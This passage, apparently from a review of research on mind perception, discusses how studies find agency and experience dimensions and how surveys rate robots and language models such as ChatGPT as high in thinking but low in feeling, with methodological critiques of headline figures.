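The studies that analyzed target averages all found one or two dimensions, and a single component dominated wherever unrotated figures are available. The studies that kept individual answers found between two and four. Weisman and colleagues attribute this difference to how the question directs attention, since their respondents compared capacities and the 2007 respondents compared characters. Two of the studies by Tzelios and colleagues partly test this explanation. One group rated each target on every capacity before moving to the next target, and the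 other rated every target on one capacity before moving to the next capacity. The largest component explained 83.3% of the variance in the first group and 82.2% in the second. Both groups saw all the targets, so this contrast is milder than the one Weisman and colleagues meant, but it suggests that averaging matters more than the order of the questions.

The choice of targets also affects how many dimensions appear, and extreme targets favor a single one. In a study that includes chairs, rocks and human adults, almost any two capacities will correlate, because the chairs have neither and the adults have both. A narrower set of targets brings out finer distinctions, specific to how those targets differ. Infants and young children differ mainly in what they have yet to develop, so planning, guilt and self-control, which people expect to develop late, end up in one factor. When Fijian respondents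 rated God instead of people, a different one of the two dimensions split, although the capacities were the same and so were most of the respondents.

The dimensions a study finds also depend on the items it includes. Malle points out that the 2007 list had nothing on perception, so no factor for seeing and hearing could emerge. The children's study shows how large the effect of item choice can be. In its first part, negative affect was a weak factor, with no loading above .46 and only 7% of the total variance, and the researchers kept it partly because it interested them clinically. For the second part, with 304 new respondents, they chose five capacities to represent each factor. Negative affect then had five loadings of at least .60 and accounted for a quarter of the shared variance. The researchers read this as support for the factor, and it does show that the five items correlate with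 one another, but the share is larger mostly because they gave negative affect five of the twenty items.

Finally, the rule for counting factors can affect the result just as much. Weisman and her co-authors published three counts from the same ratings for the first part of the children's study. Parallel analysis gave four factors. Minimizing the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra factors, gave eight. The rule from the 2017 studies, which had produced exactly three factors four times in a row, gave two. For the second part, with 20 capacities and 13 ages, the 2017 rule and parallel analysis both gave four, and the information criterion again gave eight.

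### Feeling, thinking and the pieces of agency

The number of dimensions in mind perception depends on how finely one needs to divide it, and a researcher can defend several answers. The distinctions that matter for interpreting a rating are the ones that keep appearing when the method changes.

People's ratings separate hunger, pain and fear from memory, planning and moral judgment in the 2007 survey and its repeats, in Malle's studies, in Canada and the United States, in the Fijian ratings of people and in all five countries of the cross-cultural project. The three-way division into body, heart and mind also separates them, and beliefs about children distinguish bodily sensation from cognition and control. Tzelios and colleagues cite a study of 36 animal species or kinds in which 40 capacities fell into an emotive and a cognitive group. Their own finding of a single dimension doesn't contradict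 this, because people attribute a lot of feeling to most things to which they attribute a lot of thought. The second dimension is visible because of exceptions such as infants and robots, so a set of targets with few exceptions will hide it. The split is reliable, but it accounts for the smaller part of the variation in any wide set of targets.

Some capacities don't belong consistently to one dimension. Hunger and pain are almost always on the feeling side, but pride and embarrassment have been on both, joy has fallen on the other side in North American ratings, and the placement of emotions as a whole varies across cultures. Consciousness sits between the two dimensions in the 2007 loadings, groups with hunger in Weisman's replication, and is the strongest marker of "how much mind" in Japan. Anyone who reports a score for "experience" therefore needs to say which capacities went into it,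 because a score built from hunger and pain will give different results from one built from consciousness and personality.

Agency is the weaker of the two labels. It split in Malle's studies and in Willard and McNamara's Fijian ratings of people, even though both used the stricter rule for counting dimensions. It also split in the body, heart and mind results. It remained a single dimension in the 2007 design, in North American ratings of people and God, and in beliefs about children. When it splits, one part is usually social and moral, including telling right from wrong and understanding others, and the other covers taking in information, remembering it and acting on it.

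Planning is the hardest item to place, which is awkward because it is the item closest to pursuing a goal. In Malle's first study, planning grouped with the moral capacities, along with deliberating and choosing, and in his second, setting goals did too. Weisman and colleagues find that working toward a goal groups with memory and perception, not with telling right from wrong. In Fiji, planning and thinking form a small group of their own. Wording may explain some of these differences, since setting a goal suggests reflection and working toward one suggests activity, and a beetle could plausibly work toward a goal without setting one. Whatever the reason, two targets can get the same agency score for quite different capacities. If a machine remembers and pursues goals but has no sense of right and wrong, a score that averages the two kinds of capacity describes neither accurately.

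## Where do people place robots and other machines?

The 2007 survey included only one machine, the robot Kismet, so it could not show how people see machines in general. Several teams have since collected ratings of many machines on the same scales. All of them found that people attribute very little experience to machines. The results for agency are less consistent, and the usual summary, "moderate agency, low experience", is only partly right.

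### Fourteen machines and twelve other things

Ladak and colleagues made the most informative comparison, asking Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished, 975 passed all four attention checks. Each person rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, so each entity had about 490 raters. Raters saw a name, a two-sentence description and one of three images for each entity.

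Three of the machines were chatbots: ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental-health app Wysa. Another, AgentGPT, carries out tasks by breaking them into smaller ones. The list also included the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car and four robots: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia and a robotic puppy called Jennie. It also included AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, and Meta's Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate with one another. The comparison entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

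The agency and experience scores each average two ratings from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). For agency, respondents rated how much the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how much it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated its capacity for physical or emotional pain and its capacity for pleasure. Respondents also rated the entity's moral agency and moral patiency. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Moral patiency combined how wrong it would be to harm the entity with how much moral concern it deserves.

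| Rating (0 to 100) | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest machine | Highest machine | Highest of all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Adult human, 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Adult human, 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla car, 54.6 | Adult human, 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Adult human, 95.4 |

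On agency, the lowest-rated machine is about 20% of the way from the rock to the adult human, and the highest-rated is about 39%. On experience, the figures are 1% and 14%.

Ladak and colleagues grouped the differences between entities by effect size, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. They count an effect size of 0.8 or more as large, one between 0.5 and 0.8 as medium, and a smaller one as small if the difference is still statistically significant.

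Cicero, AlphaZero, Sophia and the Tesla had the highest agency ratings. Their lead was at least medium-sized over Alexa, Siri, DALL-E, Roomba and Jennie, and small over the three chatbots. Spot and AgentGPT also scored higher than ChatGPT, the voice assistants, DALL-E, Roomba and Jennie. The chatbots did not differ significantly from one another and scored roughly in the middle of the machines.

Every machine scored higher on agency than the rock, the plate, the river and the hard drive. They all scored lower than the ant, the cat, the chimpanzee, the corporation and the adult human, and none of these gaps was small. Five machines (AgentGPT, Sophia, the Tesla, AlphaZero and Cicero) were statistically level with the chicken, the lowest-rated animal, and Cicero was also level with the toddler.

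Experience ratings varied less. Jennie scored higher than nearly all the other machines by a medium margin, Replika and Sophia came next, and most of the rest were indistinguishable from one another. Respondents rated ChatGPT, AgentGPT and Siri no higher than a rock or a hard drive. Even Jennie scored slightly below the corporation and far below the ant.

### What it means to sit next to a chicken

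The comparison with a chicken depends heavily on how people rated the chicken. Respondents gave the ant more agency than the chicken. They also seem to have given the ant more agency than the toddler, since the ant clearly outscored Cicero and the toddler did not. Few people would say on reflection that an ant plans better than a two-year-old.

The descriptions probably explain part of this. The ant's description mentions building nests with other ants, finding food and defending the colony, all of which are goals. The chicken's mentions laying eggs, social hierarchies and communication. Ladak and colleagues kept the descriptions alike in length, structure and phrasing, but not in how much they suggest goals, which one of the two agency questions asks about. The machines' descriptions differ in the same way. Those of AlphaZero and Cicero mention strategies and the best human players, and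 AgentGPT, whose description mentions complex goals, scored above ChatGPT, whose description mentions none. Many respondents were unfamiliar with some of the systems, so they may have relied mostly on the descriptions.

The toddler probably also scored low on agency because self-control makes up half of the score and toddlers have little of it. A machine can therefore tie with a toddler on agency even though respondents see their minds as very different and rated the toddler much higher on experience.

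The ratings are still useful. About 490 people rated each entity, so the averages are precise, and the broad order is plausible, with objects at the bottom, then machines, then most animals, and adult humans at the top. But a small difference between a machine and a particular animal shouldn't be given much weight.

### Other surveys that compare machines

An earlier survey by Jacobs and colleagues covered 24 characters, including humans, animals, inanimate objects, and real and fictional robots. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, the real machines were Alexa, Siri, Roomba, Sophia, the humanoid robot Atlas, the toy robot Sphero, Maslo, and Beam, a video screen on wheels that lets a distant person see and talk. Among these machines, respondents rated Beam lowest in agency and Roomba lowest in experience, and they rated Sophia and Atlas highest. They rated all these machines above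 a human fetus but below a frog in agency, and below the fetus in experience.

Jacobs and colleagues found that robots as a group scored below humans on both agency and experience, but that individual robots differed significantly from one another, even when fictional robots were excluded. Ratings also varied with respondents' age, which led the researchers to suggest that a generational shift may be under way toward accepting that robots can both act and feel.

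In *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a doctoral thesis covering eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024, Jacobs concludes that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI. This is compatible with the usual finding of almost no experience, because with scores of 5 to 17 out of 100, some respondents must have given machines more than the minimum. Someone interested in whether people attribute any feeling at all to machines will emphasize that the scores are above zero, while someone comparing machines with animals will emphasize that they are low.

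Ladak and colleagues also mention a small study by Hwang and Won, in which 36 American university students rated Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, "AI", a robot, a computer and themselves. The students rated every AI above the computer and below themselves on both dimensions. People seem to attribute more agency and experience to a machine that appears to respond or act than to one that only runs programs.

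*Wall-E vs. Terminator* (Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese, 2026) is the widest survey of robots. It collected ratings from 300 people for all 251 robots in the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, a catalogue built for research on robots' appearance. Robots were generally rated higher on agency than on experience, so the pattern does not depend on a few famous machines. The study focuses on how the ratings change with a robot's physical features. Both ratings rose with human-likeness, though not steadily.

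Tzelios and colleagues included two pieces of software, "iPhone's Siri" and Google, among their 40 targets. The article's text doesn't include a number for either one's position on their single scale. A chart of the third study shows both as lines, with longer lines meaning more mind, and the underlying weights are in a supplement.

Exact positions on that scale would not reveal much about machines anyway. The third study asked about memory, self-control, morality, hunger, fear and pleasure, on a scale from 1 to 7. If a student gives Siri 7 for memory and 1 for everything else, the average is 2, the same as for something that gets 2 on all six. A single score therefore cannot distinguish a machine that people think remembers perfectly and does nothing else from a creature they think does a little of everything. This matters little for most of the 40 targets, because people see memory and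 feeling together in them, but it could matter a good deal for machines.

### How moderate is "moderate agency"?

The surveys place machines in very different company, although all of them support a gap between agency and experience.

| Survey | Machines | Place on agency | Place on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Kismet | Between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl | About level with a dead woman |
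| Jacobs and colleagues | Eight real machines | Above a human fetus, below a frog | Below a human fetus |
| Ladak and colleagues | Fourteen AI systems | Above a hard drive, at most level with a chicken and a toddler | From level with a rock to just below a corporation |

Machines consistently receive low experience ratings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, likewise summarize the literature as showing that people see less mind in AI systems than in living things. "Living things" is a broad category, though, and every machine in the study by Jacobs and colleagues scored higher on agency than the fetus in the table.

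The 2007 robot scored higher on agency than a chimpanzee, whereas every later machine in the table scored below a frog or no higher than a chicken. A difference in scoring seems a likelier explanation than people thinking less of robots as the technology improved. The 2007 agency score counted hunger, fear and pain against a target, which favored a robot over an animal. The agency score of Ladak and colleagues is a plain average of two answers, so hunger doesn't lower a chicken's score. This difference would move machines down relative to animals even if respondents' opinions had stayed the same. The studies also used different machines, questions and comparison targets, so it is uncertain how much of the change is due to scoring.

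When respondents rated 14 machines directly from 0 to 100, none reached the midpoint on agency. Ladak and colleagues call machine agency "low-to-moderate" and that of animals as a group "moderate to high". Their wording is more accurate than the usual summary. But even "low-to-moderate" describes average answers to two questions, one of which asks about self-control, which some people may not think applies to a vacuum cleaner.

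The usual summary, "moderate agency, low experience," also makes machines seem more alike than they are. Jennie, a robot puppy, and Cicero, a game-playing program, differ by 17.6 points on agency, about a fifth of the distance between the rock and the adult human. The two dimensions can also rank machines in opposite orders. Jennie was rated lowest of the 14 machines on agency and highest on experience, and her two scores are only five points apart (21.9 for agency and 16.9 for experience). The summary fits Cicero reasonably well but fits Jennie badly.

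In the same survey, the corporation had high agency and low experience, a stronger version of the machines' profile. Ladak and colleagues raise the possibility that people will see AI systems more and more like corporations as the systems advance, but they caution that a corporation is a collective and an AI system is not. People also don't need a special concept of machine minds to see machines as able to act but unable to feel, because they already see organizations that way.

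### Does the score average high and low ratings?

A middling agency score can mean that people rate a machine as middling on every capacity, or that they rate it high on some, such as memory and perception, and low on others, such as morality and self-control. The second explanation is appealing because it matches common sense about computers, which store and retrieve information well but have no obvious sense of right and wrong.

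Ladak and colleagues' agency score leaves out memory and perception, and machines still scored between 22 and 39. A low-to-moderate score therefore doesn't depend on averaging in those two capacities. Any explanation of these scores has to account for why people give machines some credit for planning, self-control or both.

Ratings of planning and self-control could differ, however. The paper reports a reliability of .83 for these two agency questions, which implies a correlation of about .71 (.83 divided by 1.17) and leaves about half of the variation in each question unshared. The two experience questions, on pain and pleasure, are much more closely related, with a reliability of .97 and an implied correlation of about .94. The paper reports only the average of the two agency questions, so a machine with an agency score of 35 could have 35 for both, or 50 for planning and 20 for self-control.

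The planning question is also ambiguous because it combines making plans with working towards goals. A person could reasonably think that a Roomba works towards a clean floor without planning anything, but they would have to give one rating for both.

In the 2007 survey, high ratings on some agency items could have averaged out with low ratings on others, but a robot's agency score would also depend on its ratings for other capacities. For example, a hypothetical robot might be rated one standard deviation above the average target on memory, one below it on both morality and self-control, and average on everything else. The published loadings imply weights of .24 for memory, .24 for morality and .31 for self-control, so its agency score would be .24 − .24 − .31 = −.31. If people also rated it 1.5 standard deviations below average on hunger, fear and pain, its score would rise, because the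 weights on those three capacities are negative. They total −.53, so the low ratings would add 1.5 × .53, or about .80, bringing the score to about +.5. The robot would then look moderately agentic because people think it is less able to feel hunger, fear and pain. These ratings are made up, but the example shows that knowing how people rated Kismet's memory and morality would not fully explain its position.

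The three-dimensional models show that ratings of different agency capacities can vary separately, which is necessary for averaging to matter. But factor loadings describe which ratings rise and fall together, not how high they are. Memory and perception could form their own factor even if people rated a robot low on both.

The models also divide agency differently. Pauketat and colleagues describe three-dimensional accounts as separating cognitive capacities such as self-control from planning. Weisman and colleagues group self-restraint with the social emotions, and working toward a goal with memory and perception. On either account, the two questions Ladak and colleagues used belong to different dimensions, so their score averages the two. Malle's account groups planning with moral capacities, so we would expect people to rate a robot high on memory and low on planning.

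Perception causes a similar problem in the survey of 251 robots. The survey measured agency by acting and planning, and experience by feeling and sensing, according to the study's website at TU Berlin. The site defines sensing as the ability to recognize something, especially by seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting or touching. Many robots have cameras and microphones, so people could rate a robot as able to sense without believing that it feels anything. If they did, the experience scores in *Wall-E vs. Terminator* are higher than they would be for feeling alone, and the gap between agency and experience is larger than the averages suggest. The researchers have published their ratings, so this can be checked, but they did not ask about memory, morality or self-control.

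The moral ratings collected by Ladak and colleagues are the clearest sign that people judge the parts of agency separately in machines. Participants rated Cicero highest in agency of the 14 machines, but higher in moral agency than only Roomba and AlphaZero. They rated the Tesla, also among the top four in agency, highest in moral agency, with a score statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's. Adding moral questions to a score based on planning and self-control would change the machines' order.

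However, these ratings fit poorly with the other half of the averaging explanation, because machines did not score especially low on moral agency. Scores ranged from 23 to 55, and ChatGPT was level with a cat. But the wording of the questions may have raised the scores. Respondents judged how wrong it would be for a car to harm someone and how responsible the car would be, and they could give high answers because car accidents are terrible, without believing that the car can tell right from wrong. The 2007 morality item was directly about that ability.

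The published results do not settle whether moderate agency scores are an average of high and low ratings, but the data for a direct test are public. In their first study, Tzelios and colleagues had 37 students rate Siri and Google on memory, self-control, morality, sensing the environment, perceiving one's surroundings and awareness of the passage of time. If Siri's ratings for memory and perception are far above its ratings for morality and self-control, that would directly support the averaging explanation, at least for voice assistants and Australian students. If all the ratings are close to the bottom of the scale, people see little agency of any kind in a phone assistant.

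## Where do people place language models?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could survey people about a machine that many of them had used. In these surveys, as in older ones about robots, people generally credit the system with much more ability to think than to feel. Published estimates of how many people believe a chatbot is conscious vary widely, from one in five to more than nine in ten.

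### Two thirds of 300 Americans

The best-known figure, 67%, comes from Colombatto and Fleming (2024), *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. In mid-2023 they surveyed 300 US residents, roughly matched to the population in age and gender. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1, and the other 67% chose a higher number. With 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 62% to 72%.

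Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of other mental states. These ratings fell into two groups, which Colombatto and Fleming called intelligence (capacities such as reasoning, planning and remembering) and experience (emotions such as happiness and fear). People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to give it more of the states that go with subjective experience, which suggests that they understood the consciousness question roughly as intended.

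The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool. In *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024), a campus newspaper article, she said that the direction of cause is unknown. Talking to ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who already think it is conscious may use it more. The University of Waterloo's less careful press release quoted her as saying that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that an agent has a mind. The survey can't show that, because Colombatto and Fleming did not vary how much people talked to ChatGPT.

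### How a 67% headline fits with a very low average

The 67% has been misread as the share of Americans who believe ChatGPT is conscious. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported it that way and added that people think these experiences are "just like humans". Its headline also misdescribed the sample, which was of US residents, not ChatGPT users. Academic papers have made the same mistake about the 67%. For example, Peters (2026) writes in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that a majority of participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious".

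But the 67% counts every answer from 2 to 100. Suppose 33% of people answer 1. If everyone else answers 2, the average is .33 × 1 + .67 × 2 = 1.67, which is close to a flat denial. If everyone else answers 100, the average is .33 × 1 + .67 × 100 = 67.33. The headline would be 67% in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how strongly people lean towards attributing consciousness.

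A later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), analysed answers to the same question from 410 US adults recruited through Prolific in July and August 2024. This time 42.7% chose 1, and the other 57% gave ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness. The average rating was 21.5 and the median was 6, on a scale that runs to 100. These figures imply that the people who answered above 1 gave an average rating of about 37, which is still below the midpoint.

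A low answer is also ambiguous. The ends of the scale describe how clear it is that ChatGPT has conscious experiences, so 6 most naturally means "almost certainly not". But in the campus newspaper, Colombatto described the answers as amounts, from "a little bit of consciousness" to as much as a human has. A respondent who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious and one who thinks it is slightly conscious could both answer 6.

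Mistakes also push the headline figure up. Peters notes that some answers to such questions may reflect inattention, misunderstanding or random error. The scale starts at 1, so anyone who meant 1 and answered by mistake must have answered too high, which puts that person in the majority. The same mistakes also raise an average, but an accidental 3 barely moves it.

The average for experience is lower still, at 12.3 out of 100 in the 2024 survey. It comes from separate questions in which participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten emotions: admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment. People could reasonably think that ChatGPT might have some sort of inner life and still find it absurd that it feels guilt. The 67% is the share of people above a threshold, whereas the 12.3 is an average over the full scale, and the two figures concern different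 capacities.

A coarser scale can make the threshold problem worse. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a survey of 123 people, nearly all with a university degree, who rated how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness on a five-point scale. Only 11 of them (8.9%) chose the lowest point, "completely unlikely", and the paper counted the other 112 as thinking that AI could be conscious in some way. But a person who chose 2 out of 5 probably meant that it was unlikely. Nineteen people (15.5%) chose the highest point, which is a much better estimate of how many firmly held the view. Respondents were also rating whether AI *could* be conscious, which is easier to accept than the claim that ChatGPT is conscious now.

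The share who ruled out consciousness rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. If both surveys are treated as simple random samples, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.6). The 2024 participants also did a quiz in which they received advice labelled as ChatGPT's, so Colombatto and colleagues checked whether the quiz had changed the ratings. People who did the quiz first gave an average consciousness rating of 24.2, against 18.7 for those who rated ChatGPT first. If the quiz had any effect, it raised the ratings, so it can't explain why more people ruled out consciousness. Two samples 13 months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the change counts somewhat against the view that using chatbots makes people more likely to see them as conscious, since people had presumably spent more time with chatbots by 2024.

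### Before and after ChatGPT: the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a research organization, surveyed US adults before and after ChatGPT's release, so researchers can use its data to examine whether ChatGPT changed people's views. The institute asked 1,232 adults the 86 questions in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2021, and surveyed a new sample of 1,169 starting in April 2023. A one-time supplement, *AIMS survey supplement 2023*, added 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 and included questions about the minds of language models. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined the three samples, 3,500 people, and described the results as the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI.

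The main survey's questions are about how much mind current AIs have and don't specify language models. The averages below come from a summary of the AIMS paper written by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor.

| Capacity of current AIs (0 to 100) | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 |
| Rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 |
| Emotional | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 |

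All four ratings rose slightly. The average of the two thinking items went from 57.1 to 60.5 and the average of the two feeling items from 34.0 to 36.7, so the gap between thinking and feeling stayed at 23 or 24 points. Americans saw almost as much mind in AI a year before ChatGPT came out as they did in the spring of 2023. The Sentience Institute's own report also suggests stability, since only nine of its 93 comparisons between the two waves were statistically significant. One of the nine was the perceived capacity to think analytically. OwnYourAI reports a significant rise in all four ratings.

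The same summary reports that one in five US adults in 2023 believed that some AI was already sentient, far below the 67% that Colombatto and Fleming found for ChatGPT that year. "Some AI" covers many more systems than ChatGPT, so it should have drawn more agreement. Being sentient and having conscious experiences are not quite the same idea, and the samples differ, but the largest difference is presumably the answer format. Someone who thinks consciousness unlikely but possible can report that on a 100-point scale, but will probably answer "no" or "not sure" when asked whether AI is sentient.

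In the third wave, in November and December 2024, researchers gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 people recruited by the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares the two samples' answers. Prolific sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but these can't correct for other differences between people who sign up for paid online surveys and people who don't. Much of the evidence on how people see AI minds comes from Prolific, including the 2024 survey on ChatGPT and the comparison of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues.

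### Comparing the public with experts

Colombatto and Fleming presented their result as a gap between folk and expert intuitions, and the University of Waterloo put this more strongly: most experts deny that current AI could be conscious, but for most of the public it "is already a reality". The comparison is unfair as it stands because it sets the experts' considered verdict against the 67% of the public who chose anything above the lowest of 100 points. An expert who thinks there is a 2% chance that ChatGPT has experiences would say it isn't conscious if asked for a verdict, but could answer 3 on the scale and be counted in the 67%.

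A direct comparison of laypeople and experts requires asking both groups the same questions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed both AI researchers and the public. Peters cites it, among other papers, for the view that most experts in AI and consciousness science see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. Many of those experts could still give a small probability to chatbot consciousness, and the public's median answer of 6 in the 2024 survey is also compatible with their view. The typical layperson and the typical expert may therefore differ much less than headlines imply, with most of the gap between the groups coming from the minority of the public who give high ratings.

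### ChatGPT's intelligence is not its agency

The 2024 survey has the most detailed ratings of a single language model. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59.4 out of 100 for the ten intelligence items and 12.3 for the ten emotions. A principal component analysis of the 20 items gave two components. The emotions loaded on the first, which accounted for 45.3% of the variance, and the intelligence items loaded on the second, which accounted for 18.8%.

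Everyone rated the same target, so these components describe differences between respondents. The division between thinking and feeling appears even without targets as different as infants, corpses and gods. Ratings of consciousness were related mainly to ratings of experience. A statistical model that predicted consciousness from experience alone fitted far better than one that used intelligence alone, although the best-fitting model used both.

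"Intelligence" is a better name here than "agency", because the ten items are attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. They leave out self-control and morality, the two capacities that defined agency most strongly in 2007. The experience list contains only emotions and leaves out hunger and pain. Several of the emotions, such as guilt and resentment, are social, and the three-dimensional models separate these from bodily feeling.

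These choices probably affect ChatGPT's score a good deal. When Ladak and colleagues asked about planning and self-control, no machine scored higher than 39.4 for agency, and ChatGPT scored well below that. It scored 59.4 on the longer list of questions, which were mostly about knowing, remembering, communicating and deciding. The two surveys also had different samples, and Ladak and colleagues had people rate animals and objects as well. Those differences may explain part of the gap of more than 20 points. But the longer list emphasizes a chatbot's most visible abilities, so someone who thinks that ChatGPT knows a great deal and controls nothing would rate it high on that list and low on Ladak and colleagues' questions.

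The introduction that participants read will have pushed in the same direction. It described ChatGPT as having gained attention for "detailed and articulate responses spanning various domains of knowledge" and having over 100 million users by January 2023. It did not mention pursuing goals or carrying out tasks. People who had never used ChatGPT could learn from it that ChatGPT knows things and writes well, which covers several of the ten items.

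### Two studies from 2026

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, asked 46 people to rate AI in general on the 2007 capacities, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They recruited participants at community fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum. Each person then talked for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion character in the Replika app, and rated Jackie on the same capacities. The lowest and highest scores in the paper are consistent with plain averages of seven agency items and eleven experience items, the same numbers of items as in the 2007 lists. If so, this is close to a direct use of the old questionnaire on a language model, but without the 2007 weights, which raise a target's score for not being hungry.

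Participants rated AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience, and they rated Jackie, a character designed for emotional conversation, 3.92 and 2.29. Both were near the middle of the scale for agency and near the bottom for experience. About 85% of the participants used language models at least weekly, but only two regularly used an AI companion, so for nearly everyone this was a first conversation with a chatbot built to be a friend. Talking with Jackie for fifteen minutes barely changed the average experience rating.

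The agency figures are harder to interpret because they conflict. The average rating was about a third of a point lower for Jackie than for AI in general. Yet when Banks and Li calculated the change in each person's rating, they found an average rise of .22 among those who had read that Jackie was a mindless program and .52 among those who had read that she had a mind. This calculation appears to cover only 36 of the 46 participants, because the researchers discarded answers from any block of questions in which a person failed an attention check. The missing participants may account for the discrepancy, but only if they gave very low ratings. With so few participants, it is safer to conclude that the study doesn't show whether a chat raises or lowers rated agency.

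The other study asked about AI that people already use. At the end of an experiment on legal blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans from Prolific rate the generative AI systems in their daily lives, using the four questions on planning, self-control, pain and pleasure from Ladak and colleagues. Two thirds (66%) gave zero for both pain and pleasure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 survey, in which two thirds answered above the minimum, because the questions differ. For example, a person can answer 10 on whether ChatGPT is conscious and 0 on whether it feels pain.

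Nguyen and colleagues also report the reliability of each pair of questions, which shows how closely the two answers go together. It was .92 for pain and pleasure and .60 for planning and self-control, which implies correlations of about .85 and .43 (.60 divided by 1.40). In the survey of 26 entities, the correlation between planning and self-control was about .71. Some of that difference may come from the wider range of targets. Among people rating the AI they use, answers on planning and self-control share less than a fifth of their variance (.43 squared is .18), so an agency score that averages the two is a poor guide to how well a respondent thinks the system can plan.

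### The scores on one scale

The surveys used scales from 0 to 100, 1 to 100 and 1 to 7, so their raw averages can't go side by side. The usual conversion is

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

which puts the lowest possible answer at 0 and the highest at 1. Subtracting the minimum matters most on short scales. An experience score of 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 7 looks like a third of the maximum (2.31 / 7 = .33), but it is only 1.31 steps above the bottom out of a possible six, or .22.

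| Survey | Fieldwork | Target | Scale | Thinking or agency, raw | Rescaled | Feeling or experience, raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, two items each | Late 2021 | Current AIs | 0–100 | 57.1 | .57 | 34.0 | .34 |
| AIMS, two items each | 2023 | Current AIs | 0–100 | 60.5 | .60 | 36.7 | .37 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, ten items each | July–August 2024 | ChatGPT | 1–100 | 59.4 | .59 | 12.3 | .11 |
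| Colombatto and colleagues, consciousness question | July–August 2024 | ChatGPT | 1–100 | – | – | 21.5 | .21 |
| Banks and Li, before the chat | Published 2026 | AI in general | 1–7 | 4.24 | .54 | 2.31 | .22 |
| Banks and Li, after the chat | Published 2026 | Replika character | 1–7 | 3.92 | .49 | 2.29 | .22 |

In every survey, thinking scores well above feeling. The thinking and agency scores are close together, between .49 and .60, while the feeling scores run from .11 to .37. The closeness is partly luck, because the survey questions covered different things and rescaling the scores doesn't change that. The AIMS figure averages being analytical and being rational, the ChatGPT figure is mostly about knowledge, memory and decisions, and the figures from Banks and Li seem to include morality and self-control.

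A low number means a small amount of an emotion on the ChatGPT scale, but disagreement with a statement on the scale that Banks and Li used. Someone who picks 2 for "can feel pain" on their scale is rejecting the statement a little less firmly than someone who picks 1, but rescaling turns the 2 into .17, as if the person had granted the machine a sixth of full capacity for pain. A seven-point scale has nothing between 0 and .17, so hesitant answers raise its averages more than they would on a 100-point scale. This could explain some of the difference between .11 and .22.

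The targets also differ, and the vaguest one, "AIs", has the highest feeling scores in the table. Respondents who rate "AIs" may be thinking of a film robot or a humanoid they saw on the news as easily as a chatbot. The fall from .37 in 2023 to .11 in 2024 is therefore not evidence that people stopped seeing feelings in machines.

People's ratings also vary widely. The mean consciousness rating for ChatGPT rescales to .21 but the median to .05, because a large group gave the lowest rating and a minority gave high ones. Banks and Li's participants rated Jackie's experience from 1 to 5.64 out of 7, so at least one person thought the character felt a good deal while others thought it felt nothing. The size of the minority who give high ratings matters more than the mean for questions such as how many people might form a bond with a chatbot because they think it feels something.

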